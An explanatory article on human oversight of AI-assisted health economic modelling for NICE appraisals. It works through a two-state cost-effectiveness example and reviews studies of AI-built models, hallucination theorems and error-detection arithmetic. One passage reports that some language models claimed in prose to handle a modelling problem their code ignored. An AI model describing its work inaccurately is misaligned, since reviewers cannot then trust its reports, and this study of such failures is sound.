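# Which risks of AI-assisted decision modelling human oversight can and cannot reduce

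## Decision models and where AI and people come into building them

A decision model is a mathematical model that compares the expected costs and outcomes of different options to inform a choice. Health systems use these models to help decide which treatments to pay for. A drug trial may follow patients for two or three years, but the drug's costs and benefits continue for the rest of their lives, so someone has to combine the trial with other evidence to project those costs and benefits forward. Health technology assessment (HTA) is the formal appraisal of whether a health system should fund a treatment. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) carries out this appraisal. Under its appraisal manual (NICE, 2022, last updated in March 2026), the National Health Service (NHS) must fund any treatment that NICE recommends for funding, normally within three months.

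Analysts have traditionally built these models by hand, mostly in Excel, taking weeks or months for each one. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do part of that work at every stage. They also make mistakes, and health economists are debating how far human oversight can deal with them. *AI-Assisted Health Economic Modeling*, a session organised by ISPOR, the professional society for health economics and outcomes research, separates inherent risks from those that human oversight can manage. If an agency relies on reviewers to catch errors they cannot detect, it may wrongly fund or reject a drug.

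### A model with two health states

Suppose patients with some disease are either alive or dead. Under standard care, 20% of those alive at the start of a year die during it. A new drug halves the death rate, costs £10,200 for each year of life and has no other costs. Quality of life is 0.75, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is full health.

"Alive" and "dead" are the model's health states, the categories that together cover every patient. A cancer model might use stable disease, progressed disease and death. Each state has a yearly cost and a quality-of-life weight, which economists call a utility. Utilities usually come from questionnaires. The EQ-5D, the questionnaire NICE prefers, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, and a formula based on the general public's valuations turns the answers into a single number.

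A transition probability is the chance that a patient moves from one state to another within one cycle of the model, which here is a year. Modellers often cannot measure these probabilities directly. *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026) describes how they take first estimates from the literature or experts and then tune them until the model reproduces observed figures, such as mortality by age group.

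The example needs two transition probabilities, and only the one for standard care, 0.2, is given. For the drug there is a hazard ratio of 0.5. A hazard ratio compares death rates, meaning the risk at each instant, whereas a probability adds up that risk over a year in which the number of people still alive keeps shrinking. So the modeller converts the probability into a rate, halves the rate and converts back:

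- rate under standard care: −ln(1 − 0.2) = 0.2231
- rate with the drug: 0.5 × 0.2231 = 0.1116
- yearly probability of death with the drug: 1 − e^(−0.1116) = 0.1056, a little more than the 0.10 that comes from wrongly halving the probability itself.

Life expectancy is calculated here by adding up the share of patients still alive at the end of each year, over all future years. This ignores the months lived by people who die partway through a year. Under standard care the sum is 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on, which equals 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.00 years. With the drug it is 0.8944 / 0.1056, or 8.47 years.

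These appraisals usually measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by their quality. Multiplying each life expectancy by 0.75 gives 3.00 QALYs and 6.35 QALYs. Appraisals tend to centre on the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), which is the drug's extra cost divided by its extra QALYs.

| | Standard care | New drug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
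| Yearly probability of death | 0.2000 | 0.1056 | |
| Life expectancy (years) | 4.00 | 8.47 | 4.47 |
| QALYs | 3.00 | 6.35 | 3.35 |
| Cost per patient | £0 | £86,416 | £86,416 |
| ICER (per QALY gained) | | | £25,764 |

A real appraisal would add several refinements. The largest here is discounting, which gives less weight to costs and benefits the later they occur. Discounting both at NICE's rate of 3.5% a year would raise the ICER to about £29,250. The undiscounted version is easier to check by hand.

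### From a ratio to a decision

An ICER means little without a threshold, the most a health system will pay for one more QALY. The drug's ICER is £764 above an illustrative threshold of £25,000, so the drug is not cost-effective at that threshold.

Since April 2026, NICE has used a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, up from £20,000 to £30,000. Neither end is an automatic cut-off. When the most plausible ICER is above £25,000, the NICE manual requires the committee to consider specifically how certain the estimate is, what benefits it leaves out and how the treatment affects health inequalities. Above £35,000, the case for funding has to get stronger as the ICER rises. The drug in the example would fall just inside the range. A committee could well accept it, but would question it more closely than if its ICER were £24,900.

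Cost-effectiveness results often fall close to NICE's threshold. Bean, Monteil and Hewitt, in *How Have NICE Committees Applied the New Cost Effectiveness Thresholds* (2026), found 12 appraisals under the new threshold range that ended in a recommendation, and placed ten of them within that range. The sample is small, comes from a consultancy and leaves out rejected drugs. But the pattern is to be expected, since NICE urges companies to negotiate a price at which their drug counts as cost-effective. With so many results near the threshold, a model error of a few per cent can matter a good deal.

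In sensitivity analysis, modellers rerun the model with different values to see how much the answer depends on uncertain inputs. In the two-state model, a hazard ratio of 0.4 lowers the ICER to about £21,700 and one of 0.6 raises it to about £31,850. Modellers can also find the switching value, the point at which the decision would change. For a £25,000 threshold, that is a price of about £9,897 a year or a utility of about 0.773, neither far from its starting value. In probabilistic sensitivity analysis, the computer varies all the uncertain inputs together, drawing each from a range of plausible values, and repeats the calculation many times to find how often the drug comes out as cost-effective. Scenario analysis varies assumptions in a similar way, for instance by supposing that the drug stops working after five years. All these runs normally use the same code, so a wide spread of results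 does not protect against a wrong formula.

### The steps of the work, and what language models do at each

Building a model for a real appraisal involves five steps: framing the decision, finding the inputs, writing the code, checking the model and submitting it.

Framing produces the specification, a written description of the patients, the treatments being compared, the health states, the assumptions and the inputs. Language models can now draft this specification. In *Accelerating Health Economic Model Conceptualization Using Multi-Agentic Generative AI Systems* (2026), Pandey, Mansoori and colleagues gave AI agents (language models that carry out a task over many steps) the roles of clinician, statistician and health economist. The agents proposed health states, assumptions and inputs from meeting notes, published studies and earlier submissions, and experts reviewed the drafts.

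Every number in the specification then needs a source. In the two-state example, that means finding evidence for the 20%, the 0.5, the £10,200 and the 0.75. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence as a Co-Developer of Health Economic Models* (2026), Sarkar, Patel and Cook used three agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to model two drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in adults. One agent screened 25 papers and extracted the inputs, and a second built the model in Excel. The third inspected the workbook and found twelve problems, including transition probabilities that did not add up to 1. People still had to correct some invalid references and misread inputs, and install part of the code by hand.

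For the coding step, language models usually write R or Python, or produce an Excel workbook. NICE's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025) describes a trial with the consultancy Estima Scientific. The system took a Word outline and a spreadsheet of values, wrote the model in pieces, ran each piece and checked that the output made sense. The runs took between 9 and 24 minutes on language models that newer ones have since replaced. Amdahl and Grindley, in *Rapid and High-Fidelity Replication of Economic Models* (2026), rebuilt seven models from short text prompts with their company's tool, and the QALY totals came within 1.1% of the originals. Rebuilding a model with a known answer is easier than building a new one, because somebody has already settled the structure and inputs.

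Checking can be partly automated too. NICE reports a second trial, with the firm Value Analytics Labs, in which a program changed the inputs of an Excel model one test at a time and OpenAI's o4-mini checked whether the results changed as expected. At the submission step, language models write the technical report and adapt a finished model to another country. *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Automate the Adaptation of Excel Health Economic Models* (2025) covers both tasks for three Excel models and their Word reports.

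It is unclear how much time all this saves. Henderson, Bilimoria and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Large Language Models* (2026), logged their hours while building a new cancer model and an accompanying pricing tool with ChatGPT and Claude. The work took 68.5 hours, 57% less than the roughly 160 they estimate it would usually take without AI. Extending the survival curves beyond the trial data took 13 of those hours and linking the worksheets took 10. But nobody built the same model without AI to check the 160-hour estimate. The authors work for a consultancy, studied a single model and left its accuracy to future research.

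Pandey, Mansoori and colleagues, in *From Weeks to Days* (2026), report a larger gain, from 15 or 16 weeks down to 3 or 4. Their AI-built models matched only 65–70% of what experts had specified, so the real saving depends on how long it takes to correct the rest. Patel and Cook, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Automated Health Economic Model Development* (2026), report a smaller reduction in building time, of 30–40%. All three are conference abstracts from firms in the business. There is not yet enough peer-reviewed evidence to settle the matter. Imre, Németh and colleagues, in *Generative AI in Health Economic Modelling* (2026), found only five original studies, none of which reported how many expert hours went into designing the prompts and the software around them. Drafting and coding seem to have become much faster, but it is less clear whether the whole job has, once the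 time people need to check the output properly is included.

### Human oversight as review, verification and process design

"Human in the loop" can describe anything from an expert rebuilding a calculation to a manager clicking "approve". The agenda for ISPOR's *Can Agentic AI Deliver HTA-Ready Health Economic Models?*, a panel on the governance of such models, includes the question of where oversight is essential and where it is merely performative. Splitting oversight into three activities is useful because they catch different errors.

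Review means that a person reads an output and judges it. A reviewer of the two-state model might open the trial report to check that the hazard ratio is 0.5, or ask a clinician whether the drug could plausibly keep working for life. What the review finds depends on the reviewer's knowledge and on how much time and attention they give it.

Verification means checking that the model does what its specification says, usually with tests whose correct result is known in advance. For example, the drug should add no QALYs if the hazard ratio is set to 1, and QALYs should equal life years if the utility is set to 1. NICE's *Appendix C* lists 14 numerical and logical tests of this sort, beginning with a discount rate of 0%, at which discounted and undiscounted results should agree. NICE calls the list a validation checklist, but validation in the stricter sense means checking whether the model represents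 the real decision well enough to inform it. A model that passes every arithmetical test can still fail validation, for example because it compares the drug with a treatment that nobody uses any more.

Process design settles, before there is any output to review, which tasks go to a language model, where the work stops for a human decision and what records people keep. *Using Claude AI to replicate decision models*, a post on the health economics blog healthyuncertainty, describes standing instructions that take Claude through six building steps. Each step ends in checks that the user inspects before telling Claude to continue. Zasukhina and Meshkova, in *Where Not to Use AI in Health Economic Modeling* (2026), go further and keep the language model out of the calculation. On their platform, built at the drug company MSD, AI gathers evidence and drafts a readable specification, and established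 open-source packages compute the result. By contrast, in ISPOR's *Embracing the Opportunity of AI in Economic Modelling Responsibly*, a workshop whose speakers included Zasukhina, Timothy Reason of Estima Scientific counts model building among the tasks where AI provides clear value.

The modeller oversees the work first, by choosing the tools and seeing the drafts. Colleagues who did not build the model can then check the code. NICE strongly recommends a line-by-line check when AI wrote the code, as for a model built by hand. Clinicians judge whether the assumptions are plausible. The company that submits the model is responsible for all of it, whatever software it used.

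When a company submits a model, NICE requires a working copy with full access to the code. It sends this to an external assessment group, which critiques the evidence and can alter the model to see how the results change. NICE and the group have 21 days to send the company their questions, and the company has 14 days to reply. Other parties to the appraisal can ask for a copy to test. NICE does not validate the submission itself. The committee that makes the recommendation considers whether the model's structure fits the decision and whether the inputs are plausible, but it usually gets the papers only a week or two before the meeting, so it relies largely on those who examined the model earlier to check the arithmetic.

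## How to tell a risk that review can reduce from one it cannot

A committee that relies on earlier reviewers assumes that those reviewers could have found the errors. Some errors may be out of their reach. ISPOR's session on AI-assisted modelling, at its European conference in November 2026, gave Ronan Mahon of the University of Galway ten minutes on the difference between fundamental (inherent) risks and risks that human oversight can manage. The organisers listed four concerns about models that AI agents build, without sorting them into the two types:

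- Language models are probabilistic, so the same request may not produce the same model twice.
- Their choices are opaque, and people supply the justification afterwards.
- Their training data may bias them, and they may fail to come up with original solutions.
- They may have a weak grasp of the decision problem, including what patients still lack and what makes a treatment valuable.

A risk can be both intrinsic and reducible. An intrinsic risk comes from how language models produce output, so even careful review cannot remove it at the source. A reducible risk is one whose probability or harm falls when people review, verify or redesign the process. For example, language models may always invent the occasional reference, but a librarian with a database can catch most of these before anyone submits the decision model. The risk from the invented references that the librarian misses is the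 residual risk.

### The generator and the product

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. A single answer is therefore one random draw, and Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, propose judging a model by many answers. In one test they described a borrower whose debt payments came to 40% of income, and gave a rule that put anyone between 30% and 50% at medium risk. They phrased the question in five ways and ran each version 100 times at several levels of randomness. The model, gemini-3.1-flash-lite, sometimes wrongly answered "high risk", and how often depended strongly on the phrasing. Asking the model to review the ratio was not enough to fix this, and some rewordings made the results worse. It is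 a lightweight model, and stronger ones would probably do better on such a simple task.

A language model's randomness can affect the script it writes, but it doesn't affect later runs of that script. Once a modeller has saved a script for the two-state model and stopped changing it, the script gives a life expectancy of 8.47 years with the drug on every run, on both the company's computer and the assessment group's. Even probabilistic sensitivity analysis repeats exactly if the modeller fixes the starting point of the random number generator.

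A risk that review can reduce is easily mistaken for one it cannot. *AI in Health Economics and Outcomes Research Suffers from Low Explainability*, a review of 24 sources by Altrabsheh, Whitaker and Görke of the consultancy d-fine, concludes that problems such as poor reproducibility have no "solution" because language models are non-deterministic by nature. That may be true of the language model, but for a submitted decision model, keeping the code solves most of the reproducibility problem and takes almost no effort.

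Freezing the code does not correct it, however, so a wrong formula gives the same wrong ICER every time. The randomness also returns whenever somebody uses the language model again. If NICE sends questions and the modeller asks the language model to revise the code, the new version may differ in places that nobody wanted to change, and the earlier verification no longer covers it. *When AI Gets HEOR Wrong*, a classification by Srivastava, Irfan and colleagues of failures from their consultancy's own studies, describes a related problem called drift, in which the supplier updates the language model, its outputs change, and the earlier validation no longer holds. Drift can affect a process that calls the language model on every run, but not saved code.

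Freezing also addresses only one of ISPOR's four concerns, the probabilistic output. If bias in the training data leads to a poor choice of comparator, that choice remains in the product, as does a model structure that does not fit the decision. The product usually does not include the reasons for the modelling choices.

Where the code came from still affects how far to trust it. One question for ISPOR's panel on agentic AI was whether an AI-generated model that passes the good-practice standards of ISPOR and the Society for Medical Decision Making is equivalent to a human-built model that passes them too. Two identical files would be equivalent whatever their origin, but a committee knows only that a model passed, so how far it should trust the model depends on how common errors were before the checks. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 10% of human-built models and 40% of AI-built models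 start with a serious error, and that the checks catch 80% of these and never fail a sound model. About 2% of the human-built models that pass would still have a serious error, compared with about 12% of the AI-built ones. The gap would be wider still if AI made errors of a kind that the checks tend to miss.

### What the theorems on hallucination prove

Half of the sources Altrabsheh and colleagues reviewed raise the problem of hallucination, where a language model fluently states something false. Computer scientists have published several proofs that hallucination is in some sense unavoidable.

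*Hallucination Is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model and the truth as computable functions, procedures that take any question and return an answer. Its proof uses a diagonal argument. In simplified form, the proof lists every language model that anyone could build, then defines a truth that differs from the first model's answer on question 1, from the second model's answer on question 2, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

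The theorem covers all possible questions, and the mathematicians construct the correct answers so that each model gets some wrong. It gives no error rate for the questions a health economist would ask. The theorem could hold for a language model that never misreads a hazard ratio. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from this kind of result that developers can make hallucination much less likely but probably cannot eliminate it for every possible input.

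Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a language model that has rarely seen one can only guess it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) shows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from its initial training to get at least about a fifth of the birthdays wrong. A utility from one small study is a similar sort of fact. The paper also traces wrong answers to the way developers test their models. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores higher if it guesses.

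A language model can avoid hallucination by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system never hallucinates if it answers from a fixed list of known questions and otherwise replies that it does not know. Such a system may not be much use. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) notes that declining every question trivially avoids hallucination, so the important measure is how many questions a system can answer with a guarantee of being right.

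*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a language model ends up more confident in its answer than its internal components justify. This result is narrower than the title suggests, since the answer may still be correct. Reviewers therefore have a reason not to treat a confident tone as evidence that an answer is right.

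These theorems also apply only to a language model working alone. A reviewer who reads the trial report brings in information from outside the language model, so the proofs don't limit what that reviewer can catch.

### How often current models guess

Language models vary greatly in their tendency to guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a firm that tests AI models, measures factual recall in subjects including health, law and business. Its "hallucination rate" is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals). Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong, and declines or only partly answers the other 20. Its rate is 20/40, or 50%, although only 20% of its responses were wrong.

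In November 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lowest rates on the benchmark were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. Given this roughly fifteenfold difference, developers evidently control much of whatever guessing is not inherent. A modeller can also choose a more cautious model if one is available to them, but Google was offering Carbon only to selected users when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) came out in late October.

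A model with a low hallucination rate can still answer fewer questions correctly than another model. Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, had the highest accuracy on the benchmark's results page, with 68% of all questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Out of 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 would give about nine more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones.

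The better choice for a modeller depends on whether someone checks the numbers afterwards. If someone traces every number to its source, the extra right answers save work and the extra wrong ones do little harm. If nobody does, Carbon is safer, because a refusal leaves a visible empty cell, while a wrong guess looks like any other number. However, the benchmark tests recall, and modellers usually give the language model the papers it needs, so these rates do not apply to reading a number from a document.

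### Three questions to ask about an error

Whether review can reduce the risk of a particular error depends on three questions:

- Does the error leave a trace in something that a person can inspect?
- Is there an independent standard to check it against?
- Can someone check in time and act on the result?

If any answer is no, review will probably miss the error or find it too late. A change to the process can sometimes make the answer yes.

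An error can look right to a reader and still be detectable. Srivastava and colleagues found that the most dangerous failures in their studies passed a face-validity check, in which someone reads the output and judges whether it seems plausible. Independent recomputation, tracing numbers to their sources and checks the team fixed in advance caught them. Their abstract gives no detection rates, and the cases all come from one firm. But the finding is plausible, since a language model's prose is equally fluent whether or not the content is right.

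The table applies the three questions to five errors.

| Error | Trace | Independent standard | Time to check and act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | The citation | A database or the journal itself | Minutes for each reference |
| Wrong formula | The code | A separate calculation | Usually enough, given the working model |
| Unstated assumption | Indirect, in how the model behaves | Clinical judgement, longer-term data | Enough, once someone writes the assumption down |
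| Bias shared by the whole literature | None in the model | Evidence from outside the literature, if it exists | Often only after the decision |
| Lost reason for a choice | The choice, but not the reason | None | Only when the choice is made |

An invented reference is the easiest of these to catch. If neither a database nor the journal has any record of the paper, it almost certainly does not exist. If the paper is real but does not contain the number the model takes from it, the error takes more work to catch, because the reviewer has to read the paper.

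Suppose the language model writes a wrong formula in the two-state example, halving the probability of death instead of the rate. The ICER then falls from £25,764 to £24,480, which takes it below a £25,000 threshold. Setting the hazard ratio to 1, one of the standard tests, would not reveal the mistake, because both formulas then give 0.20. A separate calculation with the real hazard ratio would reveal it, and a more extreme case might too. In a subgroup where 60% of patients die each year and the hazard ratio is 2, the wrong formula gives a death probability of 1.2, which is impossible, while the correct one gives 0.84. Srivastava and colleagues describe errors of this sort, where a transition probability rises above one in a subgroup and the problem appears only when someone forces the model to recalculate.

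Unstated assumptions can do more damage than wrong formulas. The two-state model applies the hazard ratio of 0.5 in every future year, which assumes that the drug works for life. If the specification leaves this out, a clinician who reads it has no stated assumption to question. If the drug stopped working after five years and patients went on taking it, the ICER would be about £42,050. A specification template with a line for how long the effect lasts would make the assumption visible. ISPOR's panel included similar proposals, for scoring how complete a specification is and tracking where each assumption came from.

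Suppose that researchers published only the trials in which the drug did well, so that the published hazard ratio is 0.5 and the true one is 0.6. The model reproduces its sources perfectly and every reference is genuine, but the ICER is about £6,000 too low. A language model that learned from this literature will share the bias, and so may the expert reviewing its work, who has read the same papers. Trial registries and regulators' files may show that results are missing. Data from routine care may eventually show the true effect, but by then the health system will have paid for the drug for years. This risk existed before language models, and removing them from the process would not eliminate it.

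A modelling choice may be good even if the reason for it has been lost. Suppose an agent gives a cancer model three health states instead of four, and nobody records why. A reviewer can still judge whether three states are enough, which is often what matters most. But nobody can recover whether the agent considered a fourth state and had grounds to reject it. Someone can ask the language model months later, but it will generate a new explanation that may have little to do with the original choice. The process has to record the alternatives, and the reasons for rejecting them, when the choice is made.

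The answers also depend on who checks. An assessment group with the working file can find a wrong cell reference, but a committee member reading the papers is unlikely to.

### How many errors remain after review

A simple formula shows what happens when some errors leave no trace. Suppose a model contains N errors and a share v of them is visible, meaning that a reviewer could in principle find them. Each reviewer finds each visible error with probability d. If k reviewers work independently, they all miss a given visible error with probability (1 − d)^k, and the invisible errors all stay. The expected number of errors left is:

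N × [(1 − v) + v × (1 − d)^k]

Suppose a decision model contains 10 errors, 70% of them visible to reviewers, and each reviewer independently finds 80% of the visible ones. One reviewer would leave 3 + 7 × 0.2 = 4.4 errors, two would leave 3.28, and three would leave about 3.06. No number of reviewers would leave fewer than 3, because three of the errors are not visible. If better documentation raised the visible share to 90%, a single reviewer would leave 2.8 errors, fewer than any number of reviewers could leave at 70%.

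Garcia-Lorite and Merino measure a control's effectiveness as 1 − (probability of a bad outcome with the control / probability without it). Applied to the number of errors, the same formula gives the single reviewer in the first example an effectiveness of 1 − 4.4/10, or 56%. The reviewer finds 80% of the visible errors, but a company that quotes that figure as the effect of its review is overstating the effect.

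The formula makes several assumptions that often fail in practice. One is that reviewers miss errors independently. Colleagues with the same training and checklist tend to overlook the same things. If every reviewer finds half of the seven visible errors because they are obvious, but each finds only 60% of the other half, each reviewer still finds 80% on average, but two reviewers together leave 3.56 errors instead of 3.28. If they all miss exactly the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing. Language models can also share errors, so the same problem arises when one checks another's work.

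The detection rate is also unlikely to stay constant. A reviewer who knows that two colleagues have already approved the model may look less closely, and Srivastava and colleagues list cases in which fluent output discouraged scrutiny. The 80% here is only an illustration, although measurements of how many errors human experts find do exist. Human review was the most common safeguard in the literature Altrabsheh and colleagues surveyed, appearing in 58% of the sources, but few of those sources quantified how well any safeguard works.

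Reviewers can also introduce errors. Garcia-Lorite and Merino note that a control may increase the probability of a bad outcome. If one correction in ten introduces a new error, the single reviewer in the example corrects 5.6 errors and adds 0.56, leaving about 5 instead of 4.4.

Errors differ in seriousness, but a simple count ignores this. The wrong formula changed the ICER by about 5%, while the assumption of a lifelong effect hid a possible increase of more than 60%. A better measure would weight each error by its consequences, as Garcia-Lorite and Merino do when they multiply the probability of each outcome by its severity and add the results. For a funding decision, the weight might be the chance that the error changes the recommendation.

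The hardest quantities to learn are the total number of errors and the visible share. Seeded errors, which someone plants in a model to see how many a reviewer finds, can help estimate the detection rate, but only for the kinds of error that person thought of. Another method compares two reviewers' lists. If the reviewers work independently, multiplying their error counts and dividing by the number of errors both found gives an estimate of the total. In the example, each reviewer would find 5.6 errors on average and 4.48 of them would be on both lists, so the estimate is 5.6 × 5.6 / 4.48, or 7. The model contains 10 errors, but the estimate does not include the three that neither reviewer could see.

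## Framing the decision and choosing the model's structure

Some of the hardest errors to spot in a decision model arise during framing, before anyone writes code. The table shows the two-state model, without discounting, with one framing choice changed at a time.

| Choice | Change to the two-state model | ICER |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model as first described | £25,764 |
| Population | 40% of patients die each year under standard care, not 20% | about £24,100 |
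| Comparator | An older drug with a hazard ratio of 0.7 that costs £3,000 a year | about £35,800 |
| Health states | A separate state for progressed disease, where patients spend all the extra years at a utility of 0.6 | about £32,200 |
| Time horizon | Five years, not a lifetime | about £52,800 |

Halving the wrong quantity in the code changed the ICER by about 5%. The five-year horizon more than doubles the ICER, although the arithmetic is correct in every row.

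People can settle some of these choices by checking the facts. For example, NHS prescribing data will show whether doctors already use the older drug. A five-year horizon is hard to defend when the drug keeps people alive for longer. The number of health states is more a matter of judgement, because a disease is not naturally divided into states.

### One specification, several answers

Suppose an expert reviews the specification of the two-state model and adds the sentence "The drug halves the death rate for five years." That is clearer than not saying how long the effect lasts, but a builder still has to decide whether patients keep taking the drug after year five, and whether their death rate returns to normal at once or gradually.

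| What the builder assumes after year five | Extra QALYs | Extra cost | ICER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients keep taking the drug, which no longer works | 1.43 | £60,304 | £42,050 |
| Patients stop, and the death rate returns to normal at once | 1.43 | £36,949 | £25,764 |
| Patients stop, and the benefit fades in equal steps over five years | 1.78 | £36,949 | £20,742 |

The three results fall above, inside and below NICE's range of £25,000 to £35,000, although all three builders followed the sentence without making a mistake. The expert could add a line on when treatment stops, but somebody would then have to decide what happens to patients who stop early, and a specification detailed enough to settle every such choice would be the code itself.

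Smaller choices also change the ICER. Modellers often apply a half-cycle correction, which in effect counts people in the middle of the year instead of at its end. This raises the original ICER from £25,764 to about £27,300. If the builder also charges for a full year's supply of the drug at the start of each year, the ICER rises to about £28,800.

Language models make choices like these without being asked. A blogger at healthyuncertainty had Claude turn a textbook chapter on modelling into standing instructions, then told it to compare the instructions with the chapter in detail. Claude found ten differences, including some in discounting, the half-cycle correction and the checks. The blogger judged the differences generally minor and decided which to bring into line with the book.

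One of the ten probably deserved more suspicion. The book's code raised the discount factor to the powers 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and so on. Claude first suspected a bug, then explained the pattern as a half-cycle correction, and the blogger accepted this. But a half-cycle correction changes how many people the model counts in each cycle. A modeller would repeat the powers to apply yearly discounting in a model with two cycles a year. In a model with yearly cycles, repeating them would roughly halve the discount rate. The blogger checked the right decision at the right time, but still seems to have accepted a fluent explanation that was wrong.

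The choice of software can also affect the method. The British innovation charity Nesta asked an agent to estimate effects in a survey. When it used R, the agent reported effects for individuals on every run, and when it used Python, it reported effects for the whole population. Nesta traced the difference to the most popular libraries in each language. Neither method was wrong, but the agent had not chosen between them based on the research question.

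### NICE's two rebuilding exercises

Both of NICE's 2025 tests of model building started from a published model, so there was a known result to compare with. In the first, Estima Scientific's tool rebuilt a model from NG215, NICE's guideline on medicines associated with dependence or withdrawal symptoms. Estima used the published analysis to prepare the outline and inputs it gave the tool.

Total costs and QALYs differed from the original by 23% when the tool ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5 and by 37% when it ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. The tool failed to produce a working model with GPT-4o. Developers have since replaced all three language models several times, so these percentages are a poor guide to how current language models would perform. The replica reached the same conclusion about cost-effectiveness as the original, and a person who checked the code line by line found three errors in 1,500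 lines.

Estima attributed most of the deviation to differences in assumptions and modelling approach rather than coding errors. That is plausible, but a single coding error can have a large effect, Estima was explaining the results of its own tool, and NICE gives no breakdown. The tool's technical report listed its assumptions, but according to NICE's *Summary of stakeholder engagement* (2025), people at the workshop where Estima presented the results noticed that a major one was missing. The tool also gave no justification for the assumptions it listed.

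Results can be off by 23% or more and still support the same conclusion. The effect on the ICER depends on the direction of the errors as well as their size. If the extra costs and the extra QALYs are both 23% too high, the ICER does not change. If the costs are 23% too high and the QALYs 23% too low, the ICER rises by 60%. Whether that changes the conclusion depends on how far the drug's ICER was from the threshold to begin with, which is partly luck.

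The second exercise used a model of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American body that assesses the value of medicines. Value Analytics Labs fed the institute's published report into its tool, ValueGen.AI. *Feasibility of Replicating a Published Health Economic Model From an ICER Report* describes the tool as based on GPT-4, another superseded language model. The replica gave an incremental cost-effectiveness ratio of $360,000 per QALY, 53% higher than the published figure of $236,000.

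The likely cause was the difference between the two models' base costs. Each model multiplied its base cost for a patient of a given age by a factor for the health state. It isn't clear from NICE's account whether the tool misread the report or filled a gap in it. This matters for oversight because a reviewer can correct a misreading by checking the report, but someone has to decide how to fill a gap.

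The firm judged the replica fit for purpose because the main aim was to adapt the model to Britain, which it then did. Experts chose to change the discount rate, background mortality, costs, utilities and disease progression. The British version gave ICERs between £190,000 and £250,000, depending on whether utilities varied with age. These were higher than the figures in NICE's draft guidance on lecanemab, and NICE did not have enough information to work out why.

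In both exercises, "accuracy" means agreement with an earlier team's model. That team also had to choose among defensible assumptions, so a replica that differs from the earlier model is not necessarily worse.

### Newer language models

In November 2026, *Important Considerations in the Selection of AI Tools* compared two more recent language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both of which already have successors. Hirst and Yakob, who work for a consultancy, gave both the same prompt and the same two published papers. One paper described a decision tree for pain treatment. The other described a partitioned survival model for cancer, which reads the share of patients in each health state directly from survival curves. The researchers also compared versions of the cancer model that move patients between three or five states using transition probabilities.

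Total QALYs matched the published values almost exactly throughout. In the pain model, Claude's costs were within about 0.1% of the published ones. GPT-5.5 underestimated the cost of one drug by about 10% and of the other by about 18%, because it misread how long patients took them. The cancer model's extra QALYs, which go into the ICER, varied more:

| Structure of the cancer model | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
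|---|---|---|
| Partitioned survival | 97.7% | 87.3% |
| Three states | 105.8% | 82.5% |
| Five states | 98.0% | 103.7% |

*Extra QALYs as a percentage of the published value, from Hirst and Yakob.*

A rebuilt model can closely match the published QALY totals and still get the QALY gain wrong, because the gain is often a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose the published totals are 5.00 QALYs with the drug and 4.80 without, a gain of 0.20. If a replica gives 4.965 instead of 5.00, that total is only 0.7% too low, but the gain falls to 0.165, which is 17.5% too small. With the same costs, an ICER of £25,000 would become about £30,300. The close match in QALY totals that Amdahl and Grindley reported for their seven rebuilt models could hide errors of this size.

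Hirst and Yakob do not explain the cancer results. They report only one set of figures for each language model, so some of the variation could come from chance differences between runs.

Framing also includes deciding what quantity to estimate. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested 11 language models on this. In one task, a health system wanted to predict what patients would cost if it did not enrol them in a care programme. Some patients in the data had been enrolled, and the programme may have changed their costs, so the code had to account for that, for example by learning only from patients who had not been enrolled.

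When the prompt gave no hint about the problem, the five newest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote suitable code in only 2% of their answers to the health task, 23% for a similar child welfare task and 78% for a similar job training task. When the prompt explained in ordinary language how the programme affects outcomes and how staff would use the predictions, the rate rose to at least 99% in all three. The mistake would have done little harm in the health task, because fewer than 1% of patients in the data had enrolled in the programme. It would do much more harm in a model of standard care built on records of patients who were already taking the new drug.

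Writing a fuller specification therefore takes little effort and is an effective form of oversight, at least for a problem that the writer already knows about. Reading the language model's explanation is less effective. In 40% of the newest models' unprompted health answers, the text acknowledged the problem but the code did not address it, although many of these answers included a warning that it didn't.

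### What experts can settle

NICE recommends that economists give input at key decision points, particularly where an assumption is pivotal, and that somebody verify or at least document every assumption. In the two-state example, an agent could stop and ask whether patients keep taking the drug after year five. A clinician could probably answer in a minute, which would settle whether to use the estimate of £42,050 or £25,764. A complete log of assumptions helps with choices where nobody planned for the agent to stop.

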